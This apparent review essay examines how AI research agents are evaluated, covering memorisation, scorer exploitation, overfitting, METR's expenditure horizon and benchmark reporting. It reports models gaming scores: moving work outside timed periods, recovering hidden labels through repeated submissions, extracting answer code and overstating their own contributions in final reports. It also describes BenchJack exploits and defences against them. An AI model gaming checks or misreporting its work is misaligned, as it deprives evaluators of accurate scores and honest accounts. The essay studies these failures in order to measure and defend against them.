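In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also let agents use existing ideas. Agents using Opus 4.8 searched the literature for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception, then proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. The study is good evidence that agents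 can solve a well-measured problem when they can use published work. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have found the underlying ideas themselves, which Chen and colleagues did not set out to test.

Even where recall is allowed, it can be too specific. An agent that has memorised the best settings for a benchmark's exact model and hardware can score as well as one that understands why processing requests together saves time, even if it couldn't improve any other server. Evaluators could tell the two apart by changing the model, the hardware or the pattern of requests and running the agent again. They would also need to retune a human solution for the new setup, which might leave less room for improvement.

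Claims about "AI research" are harder to judge because the term covers both applying known methods and inventing new ones. A model that applies known methods well could speed up research considerably without inventing anything, as borrowed ideas did in the speedrun. But if someone uses its score to predict that AI will discover methods people have not thought of, a remembered method inflates the score just as a leaked answer would.

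## The CIFAR-10 speedrun: when agents exploit the scorer

Repeated training runs inflated both agents' scores in InnovationEval. This trick does not depend on anything a model has memorised, so it would have worked just as well on a problem nobody had written about.

When a task has no stored answer, the scorer usually has to run the agent's program, check that the output is valid, and measure something such as running time. The agent can influence many of these steps. Shao and colleagues argue that benchmarks have become more realistic by letting agents see and change more, and that each addition creates new ways to earn points without the intended skill.

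Score gaming also misleads differently from contamination. When an agent submits a fast program it remembers, the score correctly reflects the program's speed but overstates the agent's ability to devise such a program. When an agent interferes with the timing, the score is wrong about the program's speed as well. Some cases are harder to classify. An agent that finds the expected answer in a hidden file has contaminated its own test, but many evaluators call both this and gaming the score cheating.

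A scorer can also fail when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. Shao and colleagues describe one case in which an empty submission got full marks. In a test case they built for MLS-Bench, a program had to infer which variables in a dataset caused which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before effects, so a method that assumed this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

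### Training an image classifier in two seconds

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants compete to find the fastest way to train a model that classifies 94% of the test pictures correctly, using a single Nvidia A100 processor. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a program that took 3.29 seconds, and a later version took 2.59. Hiverge, whose AI agent also shares credit for a NanoGPT record, then reached 1.98 seconds.

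In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to beat that time. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, without internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's program, so the evaluators restarted them from Jordan's slower one. The scorer ultimately recorded improvements of 22.0% for Fable 5, 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT-5.5 over their respective starting programs.

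The results behind these similar figures are very different. The evaluators had lengthened the training in Jordan's program to 10.5 passes through the pictures so that it would reliably reach 94%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their improvement by cutting this to between 9 and 9.75 passes. This broke no rule, but it mostly removed the evaluators' safety margin, so neither model made the published program 23% faster.

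Fable 5 found a real improvement. Its program trains on shrunken pictures at first and switches to full size later, which makes the early steps much cheaper. The evaluators removed the changes that broke the rules from its best run and timed the result 200 times:

(1.978 − 1.828) / 1.978 = 7.6%

With its rule-breaking changes, the same solution would have taken 1.766 seconds, or 1.726 on unusually fast machines. Of the largest apparent saving, 0.252 seconds, about 60% (0.150 seconds) was real. At least one of the other four runs made no real progress, but in its final report the agent took credit for techniques that were already in Hiverge's program.

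All three models broke the rules, and Fable 5 did so most often and most inventively. Broadly, the models moved work outside the timed period or sought favourable hardware conditions instead of making the program more efficient. Whether some of these tactics were violations depends on how one reads the rules. Fable 5 seemed to treat preparing data before the clock started as fair, although the program it was competing against did that work during the timed period. It seemed to treat the hardware tricks differently, since it called only its other improvements "genuine".

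Several of the less legitimate attempts began just after Fable 5 declared its work finished and the harness automatically prompted it to continue. In its best run, it had used only half its token budget at that point. These cases are few, but they suggest that a larger budget can lead to more gaming as well as more progress, which makes scores at different budgets harder to compare.

Memory also affected the test. In early trials with a simple starting program, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reproduced Jordan's whole program from memory and Fable 5 reproduced Hiverge's, so the evaluators decided to start from the record program instead. Fable 5's main idea is also common in speedruns on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, although nobody had published it for CIFAR-10. The other two models also came up with the idea but never tried it, in Opus 4.8's case on the mistaken assumption that Jordan's program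 already used it.

### BenchJack: ten benchmarks, all exploitable

The CIFAR-10 evaluators found the violations after the runs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that looks for flaws in a benchmark beforehand. It directs a coding agent to study the benchmark's code and then get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The agent can read the scoring code while it searches, but the finished exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run.

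Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten popular agent benchmarks and found a working exploit for every one. BenchJack got a nearly perfect score on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It reported 219 flaws, but the count is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The most damaging flaws were usually that the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or that the scorer relied on results the agent could alter.

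The audit shows how easily a model could get a false score on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that published scores are false. A model would have to find a flaw without the access to the scoring code that BenchJack had, and then exploit it. Most of the ten benchmarks also mark tasks as passed or failed instead of measuring how good a solution is, but the same flaws would affect any scorer that runs an agent's code in an environment the agent controls.

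Repairs worked well only on some benchmarks. A coding agent's patches blocked almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought those four below 10%, and two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, to zero. SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable after its patch. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs, because a patch cannot easily separate an agent from a scorer built to run alongside it.

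Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

### Overfitting without cheating

An agent can also get a misleading score by overfitting, even while following every rule. Research agents usually try many ideas on validation data and keep the one with the best score. Some of that score is luck, and some may come from quirks of the validation data that do not occur elsewhere.

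*Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines an extreme example, a program called ORCETRA that automatically chooses machine learning models. ORCETRA scores every candidate on the test data and reports the highest result. This inflates the score, just as trying 20 versions of a model on a hidden test and reporting the best would.

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, released in September 2026, uses a private test to check for this. It has 29 machine learning research tasks and gives agents 24 hours for each. An agent can submit as often as it likes and gets a validation score each time. Whenever that score reaches a new best, the software also runs the submission on private test data and keeps the result from the agent. The two are then compared:

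relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

V is the average validation score over the 24 hours and T is the average private score, so a good solution counts for more if the agent finds it early. With a V of 0.60 and a T of 0.54, the gap is 10%.

On a task to speed up text generation on ordinary processors, Claude Fable 5.1's private score dropped at one point even though its validation score had just improved. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could noisy timing. Bespoke Labs warn that a gap between the two scores doesn't prove overfitting, since the private data may be harder. A gap that keeps growing as the agent submits more would be better evidence.

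Researchers disagree on how much agents overfit. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing each final submission by its test score rather than its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase probably overstates overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that did well on the test by luck.

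*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found much less overfitting. The researchers gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks and let them see only their validation scores. Over hundreds of attempts, scores on validation data and on data the agents never saw stayed close together. Overfitting became common only when the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so the finding that overfitting was rare may not hold for tasks with only a few hundred.

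Programming tasks may be more vulnerable. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, the largest being an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the programs did very well on the visible tests, but the pass rate for Claude Code's programs was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gaps grew with project size.

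Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking (score gaming). That seems too broad, because a program whose features work separately but fail together may just be unfinished. They did find some clear exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling. Separate figures for exploits, overfitting and ordinary bugs would be more useful than a single gap.

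### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR faced this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

| How METR counts a cheating run | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
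|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do.

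METR did not consider any of the figures a reliable measure of ability. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful for someone who wants to know how often the model does the job as asked, but the model's underlying ability could be considerably higher.

METR's definition of cheating includes both exploiting bugs and using forbidden strategies, so these counts mix score gaming with acquired contamination. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator using the same counting rule could get a different result.

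### What gets past the defences

The most basic defence is to freeze the scorer, which means keeping it where the agent can't edit it. Bespoke Labs grade every submission in a fresh environment separate from the agent's. This is fairly easy for evaluators who plan for it from the start, but BenchJack's results suggest that it is hard to add later.

A scorer can measure the wrong thing even if agents can't edit its code. The CIFAR-10 scorer ran remotely, and the agents changed what it measured without changing its code. Scores can also reveal hidden answers. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes an agent that worked out the answers to a prediction task from the errors reported over more than 400 submissions.

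Limiting submissions is only a partial defense. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The correct labels were on a remote server, but the agents recovered some of them by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed. Caps prevented this gaming only when they were as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming the scorer.

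Evaluators can also give less detailed feedback. In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether each submission had beaten the previous best, and the agents did at least as well on unseen data as those that saw full scores. Each submission reveals much less under this rule, although an agent with unlimited submissions could still recover some labels.

Rerunning a solution on hidden random seeds guards against scores that depend on a lucky seed. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested sometimes tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. *EdgeBench* switched to several hidden seeds after agents in a simulated walking task tuned their solutions to the single seed that the scorer reused. Prime Intellect's eight-seed check for the NanoGPT speedrun has a similar weakness because its seeds never change.

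How long reruns take depends on the task. Timing Fable 5's solution 200 times took about six minutes of training, and averaging over 200 runs instead of 16 cuts the standard error by a factor of √(200/16), or about 3.5. But if one training run takes a day, even eight reruns on the same machine take more than a week. Reruns also don't correct for a flaw that affects every run. For example, a program that does part of its work before the clock starts will look fast on any seed.

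A private final test catches solutions that fit only the data the agent could check against. The main difficulties are collecting good data that nobody else has and finding someone trustworthy to run the test. Wen and colleagues show why such a test matters. Their agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels, while two of the researchers had closed 23% in a week. But the agents could check their scores on that test as often as they liked. When the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other worked only on mathematics. Using one of the ideas to train a production model gained only 0.5 points, which could have been noise.

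The agents had therefore found something real, but it applied less widely than the 97% suggested. Even a private test can miss this if its data comes from the same source. Some of the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on harder test questions, because the same patterns occurred in both sets. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, partly because they had not predicted any of the gaming and the agents found new methods after each fix.

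Transcript review, in which a person or another model reads what the agent did, can catch tricks that nobody anticipated, but it takes a lot of work. The 15 runs in the CIFAR-10 test could have used up to 1.5 billion tokens in total, far more than a person could read, and Fable 5's own summaries did not reliably explain where its gains came from.

Models can do much of the work of reviewing transcripts, with mixed results. Shao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to review transcripts from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions, and compared its verdicts with human labels. It caught 29 of 38 runs in which the agent had copied the answer from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest runs. Copying from a paper is probably easier to spot than a subtle measurement error, so GPT-5.5 might miss a larger share of the violations seen in the CIFAR-10 test.

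The false alarms matter more when cheating is rare. If 5% of runs involved cheating and the reviewer made errors at the same rates, the share of flagged runs that really involved cheating would be:

(0.05 × 29/38) / (0.05 × 29/38 + 0.95 × 2/12) ≈ 19%

Twelve honest runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the reviewer agreed with every human label on 21 runs from MLS-Bench. Still, a person would need to check the flagged runs before they counted as failures. Runs in which the reviewer missed cheating would still count as successes, even under a rule as strict as METR's.

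## METR's expenditure horizon: comparing agents and people at equal cost

An agent that follows every rule can still get very different scores on the same task, depending on how much it may spend. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, Claude Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in a day and 82% in nearly nine days. These figures mean little without their budgets, and they don't show whether a person could have made the same progress for less money. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for that comparison, the expenditure horizon, which is the spending level at which an agent and a human make the same improvement.

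### How much a larger budget buys

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of larger token budgets. The researchers work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The table shows the average gain on five benchmarks when they raised the token limit from the top of its usual range.

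| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

So extra spending can matter a lot even on tests with fixed answers. The FrontierMath result is rough because it covers only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

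Some of the gains also come from extra guesses. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most of the benchmarks it got full credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. A budget therefore has to specify the number of attempts and the feedback on each, as well as the tokens.

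A low limit can also hide progress between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in that comparison. The problem is worse on an optimisation task, because it may have no end point.

### RE-Bench's time limits

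METR had already found that a larger time budget can reverse a comparison between agents and people. Its RE-Bench, released in 2024, has seven machine learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

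Agents start quickly because they can write code in seconds and already know the standard techniques. The experts needed time to understand the problem but kept improving for longer, so the two-hour result alone overstates how good agents are at research compared with people.

The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, with the best attempt counting. One person working for 32 hours could instead build on everything they learned on the first day, so this method may understate what people can do with a long budget.

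Giving agents and experts equal time also doesn't make their costs equal. An agent can spend anywhere from a few dollars to hundreds of dollars on tokens in an hour, regardless of what the experts are paid. RE-Bench compared the two by expenditure as well, but it left out the cost of computing for experiments, which METR's newer measure includes.

### Where the two curves cross

Let A(x) be the improvement that an agent achieves after spending x dollars, and H(x) the improvement that people achieve for the same amount. The expenditure horizon is the largest x at which the agent is at least level:

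expenditure horizon = largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x)

Suppose that people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend. An agent makes it 1% faster for $800 and then stalls. At $800 the agent is well ahead, because people would have gained only 0.32%. At $5,000 people are ahead by 2% to 1%. The curves cross where people also reach 1%:

x / 2,500 = 1, so x = $2,500

The agent's $800 doesn't appear in this calculation. Once an agent has stalled, its horizon depends only on how much it gained and what people would charge for the same gain. Two agents can therefore have the same horizon although one is far cheaper. METR discusses another measure, the cost saving, which does reflect the difference. It is the largest amount that someone could save by using the agent for part of the work:

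cost saving = largest value of (human cost of the agent's improvement − agent's cost)

| Agent's cost for 1%, after which it stalls | Expenditure horizon | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $2,500 | $2,420 |
| $800 | $2,500 | $1,700 |
| $2,400 | $2,500 | $100 |

METR considers the cost saving a somewhat better measure of economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. The cost saving seems much more useful to someone deciding whether to use the agent.

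A horizon of $2,500 also doesn't mean that two agents would be worth $5,000 of human work. METR thinks the stall happens because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second copy would mostly find the same ones. People are slower but can keep finding others.

### METR's six speedrun runs

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record to limit how much the models could have memorised. To draw the human curve, METR needed the labour cost of a 1% speedup, which nobody had recorded.

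METR interviewed two contributors who had together set 25 of the 82 records. They estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six of those records, including time spent on failed ideas. The six records produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's average was 10 hours per 1%, but on the six records from the interviews its estimates were too low. In one case, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about seven. METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to correct for this:

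10 hours × 1.58 × $150 per hour ≈ $2,400 per 1%

It rounded this to $2,500. The two methods agree fairly well but are not independent, because the correction comes from the same six records. The 95% confidence interval for the correction alone is 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900.

The true cost could be higher still. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year that were not tied to any particular record. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took. METR's estimate also leaves out the work of people who tried but never set a record, and of the researchers whose papers the contributors used.

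METR gave each of six models one run of up to $10,000 over five days to produce the agents' curves. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100 processors. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". METR thinks its harness led the agents to run too many experiments, so with a better one they might have made the same progress for much less.

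The agents' records overstated their progress, because some of the variants they kept had scored well only by chance. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution with claimed progress, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

Not all of the gains that survived were useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which helps only with that exact target. Counting only the accepted share would reduce the horizon to roughly $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,200 for GPT-5.5.

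These amounts are small next to METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human work on the speedrun. METR concluded that agents working alone had not yet had much effect on the contest. That conclusion is well supported for the models METR tested, which did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. With only one run per model, the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be luck.

### How sensitive the horizon is

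METR recalculated the horizons with two other values for the cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $1,000, the ranking of the two models reverses. Opus 4.8's horizon also falls by 96%, although the human cost has fallen by only 60%. In the worked example, the horizon moved in proportion to the human cost because the agent had stalled long before people caught up. The real agents made much of their progress slowly and expensively, so if human work is cheap enough, people overtake them early and stay ahead.

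The $14,400 figure also exceeds the run's $10,000 budget. It presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have gained nothing from the extra money, so it could be too low.

The horizon becomes very unstable when an agent and people improve at similar rates. Suppose an agent gains 0.1% immediately and then 1% for every $2,600, while people gain 1% for every $2,500. People catch up when each side has spent $6,500. If the agent instead gains 1% for every $2,550, they catch up at $12,750. A 2% difference in the agent's cost nearly doubles its horizon, and no one could measure the cost that precisely from a single run.

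If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross, so there is no horizon. An evaluator can then compare the cost of reaching one chosen improvement. In the worked example, a 1% improvement costs $800 with the agent and $2,500 with people, so the agent costs about a third as much. This ratio can be used however good the agent becomes, but it depends on which improvement the evaluator chooses.

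Having trained on the task can also distort the horizon. METR says in one place that this would make the horizon too short and in another that it would make the agent's early progress look too good. The second effect seems more likely when the agent remembers improvements that the starting program lacks, since they cost almost nothing to find. If the agent in the worked example remembered one 1% improvement and discovered another, its horizon would double to $5,000. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train on the speedrun.

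The method also requires a task on which progress is fairly steady. If people usually gain nothing for months and then make a breakthrough, a straight line describes their progress poorly. And the method compares agents working alone with people working alone, but many researchers would work with an agent. A person and an agent together could do better than either would alone, or the agent could waste the person's time.

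### Budgets in hours, tokens, experiments and dollars

METR chose dollars because a company deciding between agents and researchers pays for both in dollars. Other units suit different questions, and each makes a different kind of agent look better.

| Unit | Favours | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Fast models, and agents that run many experiments at once | The cost of tokens and hardware |
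| Tokens | Expensive models that need few tokens | Experiments, and price differences between models |
| Experiments | Agents that reason at length before each test | The cost of that reasoning |
| Dollars | Cheap models, and users with discounts | Waiting time, and changes in price |

Hours are the easiest unit for measuring people's effort, but they do little to limit an agent's. ALE-Agent called its models thousands of times during the four-hour contest it won. A human rival could not have bought extra hours, although a team could have divided the work.

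Tokens are easy to count, but their prices differ. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, so the same token budget costs four times as much on Astra. Text that Astra has already processed costs only $0.40 per million tokens to read again, so an agent that rereads a long history at every step can use a huge number of tokens without spending much.

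A limit on experiments is most useful when computing is scarce, as it is for researchers who train large models. It would have changed METR's test considerably, because the agents spent most of their money on experiments. But an agent could still spend thousands of dollars planning each experiment.

Measuring in dollars combines all these costs if everyone pays similar prices. Discounts, cheaper overnight processing and company contracts can reduce the price below the public one, and a developer testing its own model may not pay the public price at all.

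Evaluators usually leave out failed runs, whatever unit they use. If someone runs the $800 agent three times and only one run gains 1%, the improvement cost $2,400, and the saving falls from $1,700 to $100. Prime Intellect's best results also came from the most promising of several runs, so their full cost includes the abandoned runs.

The cost of building the harness is harder to assign. METR tried earlier versions of its setup, discarded the runs that started from an old record, and repeatedly changed the task after agents cheated. The $10,000 covers none of this. Leaving it out is reasonable if many people will reuse the harness, since each user would bear only a small part of the cost, but misleading if a team spends months adapting a harness to one task and reports only the cost of the final run.

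### ARC Prize's plots of score against cost

A score at a single budget doesn't show how performance changes with spending, so some evaluators publish scores at several budgets. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, plots score against cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins the points for one model at different reasoning levels. The line typically flattens as the model reasons for longer, showing roughly where extra spending stops helping. ARC Prize's tests are puzzles and games, but the same kind of plot would work for optimisation tasks.

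Such a plot also shows which models are worth considering. If one model is both cheaper and better than another, there is little reason to use the second. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier on its own combined index, with the rest from Anthropic and Meta.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's tests, consists of interactive games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. The model used the standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it plays.

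*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize says the alternative to its standard harness preserves the model's reasoning and shortens long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. The 37-point difference is larger than most differences between competing models, so each result on the plot needs a harness label as well as a cost. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a harness of this type by December.

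Contest entries are much cheaper. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.0% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Faisal gives the top score in 2026 as 91.25%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has listed a limit of $50 of computing for 120 contest tasks, or about $0.42 each. If the 2026 limit was similar, the improvement came from better methods rather than more spending. But the cost per task does not include the teams' work in designing these systems specifically for the contest.

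Some low costs were measured on a different test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for $2,986, compared with $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper system played the public demonstration games, which its developers could study in advance.

According to its notes, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Taken literally, this would exclude the $26,000 run. Such a limit keeps the plot readable, but it also hides what a model can do at higher cost.

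### Why a fixed dollar budget drifts

A dollar limit is precise on the day of the test, but it buys more AI work each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen since 2023. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, it fell by about 47% per quarter:

1 / (1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 13-fold per year

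At that rate, work that costs $3,900 one year costs $300 the next. FrontierMath Erdős limits each attempt to $300, so a model tested in 2027 could do about as much as a 2026 model with 13 times the budget. If the 2027 model solves more problems, the score alone won't show whether it can do things older models could not do with any budget.

The drift is fastest for new abilities. According to a summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of a new ability initially falls 75-fold per year, slowing to 4.7-fold per year after two years. A difficult new benchmark mostly tests abilities that models have only just acquired, so the average rate may understate the drift. In November 2026, for example, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the index score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after ARC Prize tested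 Astra.

An evaluator can't solve this by dividing the budget by 13 each year, because that would cancel out some of the progress a benchmark is supposed to measure. Much of the fall comes from better models that need less computing for the same result.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Roodman's estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's averages over the public prices of hundreds of models. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data for this were poor because the token counts came from a single period.

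Contamination can make prices appear to fall faster than they do. If a cheap new model has seen some of a benchmark's questions, it can reach a given score at a lower cost without being more capable. Zhu removed six benchmarks that were possibly contaminated. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of three statistical methods, the part of the price fall due to rising capability roughly halved. The third method gave a smaller change that could have been chance. So a set of benchmarks can rank models well but still be unreliable for measuring how much more capability a dollar buys.

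Lower prices do not necessarily make evaluations cheaper, because evaluators may use newer models that cost more per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen. On ARC Prize's puzzles, however, the cost per task fell in a year from about $4,500 with OpenAI's o3 to $12 with GPT-5.2, largely because the later system ran fewer attempts in parallel.

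Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing falls much more slowly than the price of a given AI result, so experiments slow the drift on research tasks. Suppose that experiments account for $640 of the agent's $800 in the worked example. If the other $160 falls 13-fold, the total drops only to about $652. The agent still stalls at 1%, so the expenditure horizon stays at $2,500, but the cost saving rises from $1,700 to about $1,848.

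To compare models from different years, an evaluator could rerun the older ones over the same wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for token limits. But an evaluator can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. If evaluators recorded the tokens, processor-hours and prices of every run, later researchers could at least recalculate its cost.

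## What published scores disclose: an audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues examined 41 documents that report AI test results and based their main figures on 38 of them. Of those 38, only 13% fully described the harness and budget, and none fully addressed all five types of contamination.

### How the audit worked

The sample had 12 system cards (documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model), 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. Seven organisations produced 21 of the 41 documents. The benchmark papers were chosen at random from 135 candidates.

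Two coders who had not helped design the study read every document. For only the first capability score in the main text, they marked eight items as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. This rule stopped them from picking a flattering or embarrassing example, but it made the result depend on which test came first. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for example, the description of the NanoGPT test does not include a time limit or number of attempts. The description of the next test, in which agents train an existing model further, includes a five-hour limit and a note that agents could use the internet.

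| Item | Fully reported | Fully or partly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups of questions | 39% | 58% |
| Harness and budget | 13% | 92% |
| Controls for direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Controls for derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Controls for temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Controls for distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Controls for acquired contamination (21 documents) | 5% | 38% |
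| Whether others can generate a fresh version of the test | 11% | 50% |

To count as fully reporting its harness and budget, a document had to identify the harness and give at least two of four details: the harness version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluators combined several attempts into one score. A document could meet this standard without stating the budget, so the 13% is not the share that stated one.

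System cards did worse than benchmark papers on this item, although Angulo and colleagues had expected them to do better. None of the 12 system cards passed, compared with four of 19 benchmark papers and one of seven outside reports. No system card fully reported any of the eight items. Angulo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of space, since one card may cover dozens of tests. That is plausible, but a developer could put the details in an appendix.

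### What the coders' disagreements do to the figures

The coders often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the eight items, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder also recoded five documents and got a kappa of 0.84 against their earlier codes, so carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

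Pooling all the items raises kappa to 0.46, but the coders' observed agreement stays at 0.759. Kappa rises because pooling mixes items that are nearly always absent with items that vary, which lowers chance agreement from 0.693 to 0.554.

Kappa can also understate agreement. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of documents, yet kappa was 0.00 because almost every code was "absent". Neither coder found a document that fully reported this item, so the finding that no document fully addressed all five types holds with either coder's codes.

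Other figures depend heavily on how an adjudicator, one of the researchers, settled disputes. The 39% for subgroup scores could have been anywhere from 14% to 51%, and the 5% for acquired contamination anywhere from 0% to 45%. That 5% represents a single document one of the coders had wanted to exclude.

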